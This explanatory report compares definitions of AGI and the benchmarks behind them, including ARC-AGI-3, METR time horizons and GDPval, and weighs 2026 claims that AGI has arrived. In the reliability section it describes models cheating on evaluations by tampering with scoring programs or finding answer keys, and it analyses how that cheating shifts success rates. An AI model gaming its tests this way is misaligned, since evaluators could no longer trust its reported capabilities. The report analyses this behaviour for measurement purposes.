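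Hendrycks and colleagues based the structure of their AGI definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over about a century. Researchers gave large numbers of people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests an underlying ability, such as reasoning or working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and listed tasks for each. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system must score 100% to qualify as AGI.

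| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

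Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information. One sample task is to recall today what a user discussed yesterday. Both models also scored zero out of four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are invented facts that a model presents as true.

The total is a weighted sum. If w is the weight of an ability and s is the system's score on it, from 0 to 1, then

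total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀.

A system that scores zero on one ability can get a total of at most 1 minus that ability's weight, however good it is at everything else. With ten equally weighted abilities, a system that is perfect except for having no long-term memory scores 90%. Changing the weights would change the two models' totals.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Most a system can score without memory storage |
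|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; the other seven share 40% | 41% | 74% | 94% |
| 40% for memory storage; the other nine share 60% | 18% | 38% | 60% |

GPT-5 was therefore three-quarters of the way to AGI if the weights favor school subjects, but less than two-fifths of the way if they favor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings would be reasonable. The threshold for AGI stays the same as long as every weight is above zero, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks on every ability. This makes the definition of AGI more robust than the percentage that people quote.

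Adding up the scores also fits badly with the paper's own comparison of a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, the lowest score or the product of all ten would be a better summary, and GPT-5 would get zero on both. The paper concedes that the total can mislead and recommends publishing all ten scores.

The main scientific objection is that psychologists validated the tests on people, and a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. For example, repeating a list of digits tests a person's memory because people find it hard, but any computer can do it. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that a century of human data cannot show whether adapted tests still measure the same abilities when a machine takes them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by specifying tasks instead of fixed sets of questions,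 so anyone can try reworded versions and use the best test available at the time. A good score on one dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient.

"A Definition of AGI" also gives no credit for some workarounds, which it calls "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, and a model with shaky knowledge can search the internet. The paper argues that rereading shouldn't count as memory, even where it does the job, because it is slow, uses a lot of computing power, and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That argument depends on today's engineering and could stop being true.

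A score of 100% is also harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of all ten areas, which most people with a degree lack. When the paper appeared in October 2025, its authors thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### Google DeepMind's profile of 2026

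Burnell and colleagues published a follow-up to the levels framework in March 2026. Their scheme also has ten parts, which they call cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

Hendrycks and colleagues also drew on the psychology of human intelligence, but their list differs. They give mathematics and speed a tenth of the score each, while Burnell and colleagues put mathematical knowledge under memory and measure speed alongside the faculties. Burnell and colleagues also make attention, metacognition and social cognition separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities. Both lists seem reasonable, but the same model would probably look closer to AGI on one than on the other.

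Under the 2026 scheme, evaluators would test each faculty by giving the same private tasks, instructions and tools to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They do not name either result as the point where AGI begins.

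Fewer people than you might expect are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is higher. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 1 in 11, and about 91% of the sample would fail a "human-level" test of this kind.

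The profile avoids arbitrary weights, but as published it is a plan, illustrated with profiles of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and they are working with academics to fill them. They also leave the use of tools to be decided test by test. A history quiz measures a model's memory only if the model can't search the internet, but then it doesn't measure the product that people use.

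### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, rejected the idea behind all of these tests. He argued that skill is weak evidence of intelligence because, in Fletcher and Khan's summary, a developer can produce it with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, a player who reaches a given chess rating after 500 games is far more intelligent than one who needs 50 million, though a skill test would score them equally.

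Chollet built a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. ARC Prize, a non-profit he co-founded, runs competitions on these puzzles and keeps some of them private. It released a harder second version after systems began to beat the first by using much more computing power. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. Models have improved a great deal since, and the top score on a third version, released in March 2026, rose steeply within months.

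Chollet's measure is a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI. He proposed a threshold separately in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Because no single score can settle the question, a developer cannot meet this definition by training for one benchmark. Somebody has to keep looking for such tasks and fail to find any, and Chollet did not specify how long they must look.

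Critics answer that ARC measures skill at one kind of puzzle. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something that people have. This is a good defence of the test when a system fails, but a much weaker one when a system passes, because the developer may have found a method that works on grid puzzles and little else. Replacing the puzzles reduces that risk, but scores on different versions can't then be compared.

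### Goals in every possible environment

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed people from the definition altogether. In 2007 they proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and they wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

The agent π is any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything a computer could simulate that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. An agent's intelligence Υ is its average success across all such environments, weighted toward simpler ones so that each extra bit of K(μ)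 halves an environment's weight.

Two environments whose shortest programs are 10 and 12 bits long have weights of 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other gets 3.7/4,096 toward its total score. An agent with those results reversed gets 1.3/4,096. The first agent gets almost three times as much from the two environments, although both agents average 0.5.

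Nobody can compute the full sum, because it has infinitely many terms and, more fundamentally, because no program can compute K for every object. If one could, someone could use it to write a short program, say of 10,000 bits, that goes through all objects in order and prints the first whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be a 10,000-bit description of the object, which is a contradiction.

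The value of K also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language affects how agents rank. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score, and they concluded that the measure is subjective. This is a worse problem than uncomputability, because researchers can approximate an uncomputable number by sampling, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 with short random programs, but they still have no way to determine the right language from the samples.

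The formula also ignores the resources an agent uses, so an agent that needs a billion years to choose each move gets the same score as a fast one. Fletcher and Khan contrast it with the work of Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter's measure has been valuable to theorists because it states precisely what "general" could mean without reference to humans. However, it ranks agents without setting a threshold for AGI, so it can't settle whether a particular product qualifies.

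### Does "human-level" refer to anything?

All of these definitions except Legg and Hutter's formula use people as the standard at some point. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this standard does not exist, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to combine them. Majumdar adds that choosing a representative group would not be enough, because humans are not general either. They are good at what their surroundings demanded of them and fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with large numbers.

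"Able to solve any problem" is no better as a definition, because no computer can solve every problem. For example, none can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If a definition leaves such problems out, its meaning depends on which problems remain. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed.

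Definitions of AGI compare AI systems with different groups of people, so the same model could pass against one group and fail against another. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues use people who finished secondary school. OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans".

"Human-level" can still be a useful standard even though people vary. Horses vary too, but engineers still use horsepower because James Watt set it at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute and others adopted his figure. A definition of AGI can likewise fix the meaning of "human-level" by specifying the tasks and the comparison group. The choice is a convention, as Majumdar says, but people can apply it consistently and check one another's results.

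Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. How alarming that is depends on which of Majumdar's two measures of "small" is used. The first is roughly the share of the mix that changes. If 3% of the mix changes, an average score on a scale of 0 to 100% can fall by at most 3 percentage points, and the same limit applies to any other share. A system that averages 85% against a threshold of 80% would therefore still average at least 82%, so only systems very close to the threshold are at risk. Under the second measure, a slight alteration to every task at once, such as rewording all the questions, also counts as small. The average can collapse after such a change, which is a good reason for evaluators to test reworded questions.

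The last of Majumdar's results is that no computable procedure can always decide correctly whether a given system is AGI. The proof uses a classic theorem about what programs can determine about other programs. Evaluators can still judge a system from a sample of its behavior and accept some risk of error, as driving examiners do, if someone has the authority to set the acceptable risk.

### Who would decide

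Few of these definitions give anyone the authority to declare that AGI has been reached. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems for themselves and publish different scores, and leave readers to decide which grader is reasonable. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, but they do not name one. ARC Prize scores systems on its private puzzles but leaves open whether a score amounts to AGI. Mann's test identifies its judges most clearly, as employers who would risk their own money when deciding whom to hire.

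| Definition | What it measures | Where the line is | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Paid work | Outperforms humans at "most" of it | Nobody named |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Getting hired | Half of all jobs, weighted by money | Employers |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Rank against skilled adults, and breadth | 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks for "Competent AGI" | Nobody named |
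| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten mental abilities | 100%, so full marks on all ten | Anyone who wants to grade |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Ten cognitive faculties | None fixed; the median on all ten is one marker | An independent auditor, not named |
| Chollet (2019, 2024) | Efficiency in learning new skills | Nobody can find tasks easy for people and hard for AI | ARC Prize for puzzle scores; nobody for AGI |
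| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Success across all computable environments | None | Nobody, since the score is uncomputable |

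## What does "human-level" mean in a test, and against which humans?

A test result is "human-level" when it matches what a particular group of people achieved on the same test. Somebody has to choose those people, decide how much to pay them and how much time to give them, and pick one number to summarize their scores.

### Choosing the people

In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of "superhuman" performance. When a baseline is poorly documented, readers can't tell which people the model outperformed, even if the baseline is sound.

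Whether an AI model counts as human-level can depend heavily on the expertise of the people it is compared with. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. In 2025, it asked contractors to make repairs to its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that took half as long as the contractors would still take 2.5 to 9 times as long as the staff.

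A small sample gives only a rough baseline, even when the researchers chose the people well. If ten people take a test, the median score of the population they come from could plausibly lie anywhere between the second-best and second-worst of their scores, a range that contains it about 98% of the time.

People who fail also complicate baselines measured in time or number of moves, because they have no completion time or final move count. Researchers usually leave them out, so the "median human" is the median of those who succeeded. This matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles.

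### The people behind ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private.

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. ARC Prize excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort. Chollet, posting as Francois on the forum Hacker News, wrote that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the PhD-level experts whom other benchmarks use.

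ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished every level. The figure was bound to be 100% because ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games and revised or dropped those that fell short of this standard. With ten testers, a game that only one person in five can solve still has a 62% chance of passing.

Individual players, however, often failed to finish a game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%). In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. A later experiment, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), collected 144 solutions to the public games from 64 paid online participants, but it kept only successful attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often people fail.

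momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. That goes too far, because ARC Prize published its rules and released the replays for the public games. But the complaint is right that the 100% describes what a panel can do between them, while a model has to play every game itself.

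### How the score works, and how it changed

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person took. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the model's number of actions, the score for that level at launch in March 2026 was

min(1, (h / a)²).

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the test's human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished a level in 100 actions when the baseline was 10 scored (10/100)², or 1%. A model that took twice as many actions as the baseline scored 25%, and one that didn't finish the level scored zero.

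ARC Prize has since changed both parts of the rule. The baseline is now the "upper median" of the people who finished the level, which means third place if four or five people finished. The most a level can earn has risen from 100% to 115%. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints a formula under which the maximum would be 132%, but *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives it as 115%.)

Suppose that five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions, and a model takes 36.

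| Human used as the baseline | Actions | Model's score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 31% |
| Second-best (rule at launch) | 24 | 44% |
| Upper median (current rule) | 30 | 69% |
| Mean | 32 | 79% |
| Slowest | 50 | 115% |

ARC Prize gave good reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could stop a player from matching the baseline. A player could also beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%. However, the new baseline is less typical than a median of all players, because it counts only those who finished the level. Only two of the 12 people who tried the public game sp80 finished its last level, so the baseline there is the slower of those two, who still did better than the other ten. Where only two or three people finish a level, the old and new baselines come from the same person.

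A model's score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because later levels are harder. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that clears the first four levels of a five-level game gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

A model can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without matching human efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes that score as completing every level while matching or surpassing human efficiency. In a five-level game, a model that scores 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to average 100%, and it can score 70% while using almost 20% more actions than the human.

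ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a stopped model also can't score on the later levels, which carry more weight and which it might have played well.

The scores at launch were so low that small changes reordered the models. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for xAI's Grok-4.20. By 20 April, the revised paper put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok with 0.10%. The new rule doesn't explain GPT-5.4's fall, because it could not lower the score of a given run. ARC Prize also released new versions of at least 15 public games along with the rule, so it may have changed the private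 games too.

### What an average person would score

Few individual players would reach the 100% reference point. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI based this estimate on ARC Prize's published gameplay logs, which cover the public games, but did not show its calculation. It also had an interest in a low figure because its own model's scores were low.

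The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* claims instead that humans reliably score above 90%. ARC Prize's data rule this out for its own testers. For each public game, ARC Prize lists how many levels the players cleared in the ten best attempts. Even if all these players had matched or beaten the human baseline for efficiency, their unfinished levels would have limited their average score to about 72%. The average over all attempts must be lower, since real players also lose points for wasted moves, so an estimate of 48% is believable.

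### GPT-5.6 Sol and what a model may remember

The harness, the software around a model during a test, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. In March 2026, ARC Prize said it would use only a bare connection and one short prompt for official scores, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of whoever built the harness.

ARC Prize had evidence for this policy. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The strategies people had built into the harness did not carry over to every new game.

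OpenAI objected to a different feature of the official test. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and when OpenAI looked at the runs, it found that the setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, though Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's earlier thinking, and "compaction" summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. In OpenAI's own tests on the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

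The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then the official record. The two scores aren't comparable because Sol's is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. It's also unclear which set is harder, since the paper describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI, but ARC Prize later described the public ones as harder in its testing policy.

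In reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He admitted that companies' models would then run under different conditions, but accepted this as long as the companies clearly report settings and cost. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which seems right.

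Chollet's rule excludes the Duke harness and allows OpenAI's two settings, but cases in between are harder to classify. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the Strands open-source toolkit for building AI agents raised Opus 5's score to 99.95%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) recorded 30.16%. The toolkit is a general product, but Strands presumably ran it on the public games, since outsiders don't have the others. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a suitable program can score 100% on the public games, and ARC Prize released one that does so by replaying human moves.

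### Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, both on the semi-private games.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long histories.

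ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

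More thinking made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer actions, but it hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores may be luck.

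The case for using the 62.7% score is that every company's model gets the same interface, so readers can tell how much one model improves on another. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that scores which depend on a company's hidden memory system measure the model and that system together. Constantin notes that many reports, including one from her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

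The 99.9% score describes the system customers can use. It also reflects conditions closer to those of the human testers, who could remember their earlier moves. Under the Standard harness, Astra kept only what it had written down after each move. The Provider Adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people do, though the Standard score is better for ranking companies' models.

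Neither number shows how Astra became so good. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could train a model on millions of generated lookalike games, and ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, by design or by accident. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly matched numbers to colours without being told which stood for which.

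Whether 62.7% is human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. It is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester, though on the public games, and well below the 100% that represents the typical successful player. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, a figure that EconoTimes (2026) attributes to the Provider Adapter run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated and cites only the 99.9%. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

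Counting actions also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, and the 62.7% run about $475. Both runs' total costs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize values the electricity a human brain uses per game at $0.00067, but it paid its testers roughly $14 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. That wage is the fairer comparison for anyone choosing between a person and a machine.

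### How reliable is reliable enough?

A baseline measures how well people do, but a threshold also has to specify how often the machine must match them. Most tests give credit for solving a task once. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark of 544 elementary questions that checks whether a model succeeds every time, including on slight variations. This standard is much stricter, because a model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

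To calculate a model's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take on each of its tasks, mostly in software, counting only successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, since models fail more often on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

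In late 2025, METR estimated both horizons for two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last row below extends the same curves to 90%.

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 90% (calculated from the rows above) | about 7 minutes | about 12 minutes |

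Opus 4.5 would pass a threshold of "four-hour tasks" at 50% reliability but fail one of "half-hour tasks" at 80%. Which model ranks higher also depends on the success rate required, although the uncertainty is too large to be confident of the order. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Newer models have far exceeded these figures, but anyone who writes a threshold in hours still has to state the success rate.

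The hours in these figures are the time a person needs to complete the tasks. A model may finish in minutes or fail immediately, so none of the figures means that it can work unattended for four hours. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can mostly check, unlike much professional work.

Cheating also affects the success rate. A model may pass a task by tampering with the scoring program or finding the answer key. Suppose a model solves 55 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 15. Its success rate is 55% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 65% if the evaluator drops those 15 tasks. If the pass mark is 60%, the model fails only when cheating counts as failure. In 2025, METR usually counted detected cheating as failure. That makes sense for an employer who needs the work done, but a safety evaluator may also want the rate that counts cheating as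 success, because a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly.

### Work judged by professionals

Some work has no answer key, so people in the same occupation have to judge it. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, takes this approach. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. They also produced the human answer to each task, which took about seven hours on average.

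Other professionals from the same occupation then judged whether the model's work was better than the human's, as good or worse, without knowing which was which. The human baseline is therefore one experienced practitioner per task, which is a higher standard than the members of the public who played ARC-AGI-3 but a lower one than the best people in the field.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 Thinking. Whether that is a clear lead over the professionals depends on how many of the comparisons were ties. If model and human are equally good and 40% of comparisons are ties, each wins 30%, so each wins or ties 70% of the time. A threshold on this scale should therefore require more wins than losses.

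Expert judgement is also noisy. Two graders comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 71% of the time. GDPval also grades the model's first answer to a complete brief, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what the client wants and revising the result.

GDPval is closer than ARC-AGI-3 to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to economically valuable work. But OpenAI did not include a GDPval score when it announced Astra, as EconoTimes noticed.

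## Who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived, and how did others judge the claim?

In 2026, an investment firm, four academics, the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, some more firmly than others. They meant different things by AGI, and none of them had tested a system against a pass mark set beforehand. Their critics mostly accepted the published test results but rejected the conclusion.

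### An investor's definition

Early in 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia, which invests in technology companies, defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". A system qualifies if it has some background knowledge and can reason with it and keep trying until it reaches an answer. Sequoia thought that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had begun to do this, and described one that worked through a recruiter's problem in 31 minutes. It conceded that such a loose definition would not settle any philosophical debates and that agents sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

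Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that even a straight line fitted to data "figures out" a prediction for a number that wasn't in the data. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fitted line doesn't reason or try again, but he is right that the definition excludes very little. It specifies no tasks or success rate, so an agent that figured out one problem in a thousand would still meet it.

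### Four academics in *Nature*

In early February, the journal *Nature* published a more careful argument by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist. Unlike the year's other claimants, they were academics with no product launch to promote.

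They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accepted that any exact threshold for how much ability is enough would be arbitrary, and used clear cases instead. People have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it calculates better than anyone.

Next, they removed requirements that no individual person meets. As Erika Johnson reports for their university, they held that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. What remains is a comparison with single human beings, whom we judge by talking to them and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen put the conclusion this way: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are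 large language models.)

The four sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. They judged that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers. They named no test or judge for "competent" creative reasoning, though anyone can check a medal score.

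Much of the article answers objections. Readers of Daily Nous, several of them philosophers, found weaknesses in the answers.

| Objection to calling models intelligent | The academics' reply | A problem with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| They invent facts | People also have false memories and biases | Elisa Freschi: models make kinds of mistakes that people don't |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one | On Chollet's definition, efficient learning is what intelligence means |
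| They have no body | Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence | Daniel Story: the academics' own definition refers to what humans can do, and some of those tasks involve movement |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked | Will Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |

The replies work best against people who demand more of machines than of each other, and less well against someone who consistently applies a different definition to both. The article also assumes that humans have general intelligence. It sets aside the view that nobody does, which is close to what Majumdar argues. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), adds that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", as though the technical term meant only what its words ordinarily mean.

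### Feser's reply

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejected the definition as circular and too broad. He argued that it is circular because "cognitive" tasks are usually just the tasks that need intelligence. He also argued that it is too broad because a definition based on performance can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish it from pyrite.

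Feser's remaining objection was that mathematics and language are products of intelligence rather than its essence, much as water's clarity and liquidity result from its chemical make-up. He located the essence in three connected abilities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning from one proposition to another.

Feser went further and argued that we already know computers lack intelligence. Borrowing terms from the philosopher John Searle, he held that a program responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He argued that more data or a better algorithm makes the simulation more convincing, just as a stage magician may improve a trick without coming any closer to real magic. Feser considered this a conceptual point, so he denied that the two sides were offering rival explanations of the same evidence.

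The charge of circularity is fair, but the problem is easy to fix. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both replaced "cognitive tasks" with lists of particular abilities. Feser's argument relies more on the comparison with magic, which assumes what he needs to prove. We know a magician's methods can't produce magic, but whether computation can produce understanding is in dispute. Brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings, so Feser needs to explain why brains are different. He refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a fuller defence.

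Commenters on Feser's blog asked whether there was any task that computers would never be able to do because it requires real intelligence. If there is none, Feser and the four academics could agree about everything that any machine will ever do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so no benchmark could settle their disagreement.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, made a less sweeping objection. He accepted that we infer intelligence from evidence, but said the evidence includes how an answer came about. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance in an ordinary grocery, but a glance isn't enough if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, an unaided person's good answer is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine that engineers built to produce such answers.

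This reply is stronger than Feser's because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what computers can't do. It also fits the worry about test questions leaking into training data. But it only weakens the evidence. Maudlin bases his firmer claim, that output alone could never be enough, on the look-up table that Shannon and McCarthy imagined.

### Huang and the billion-dollar company

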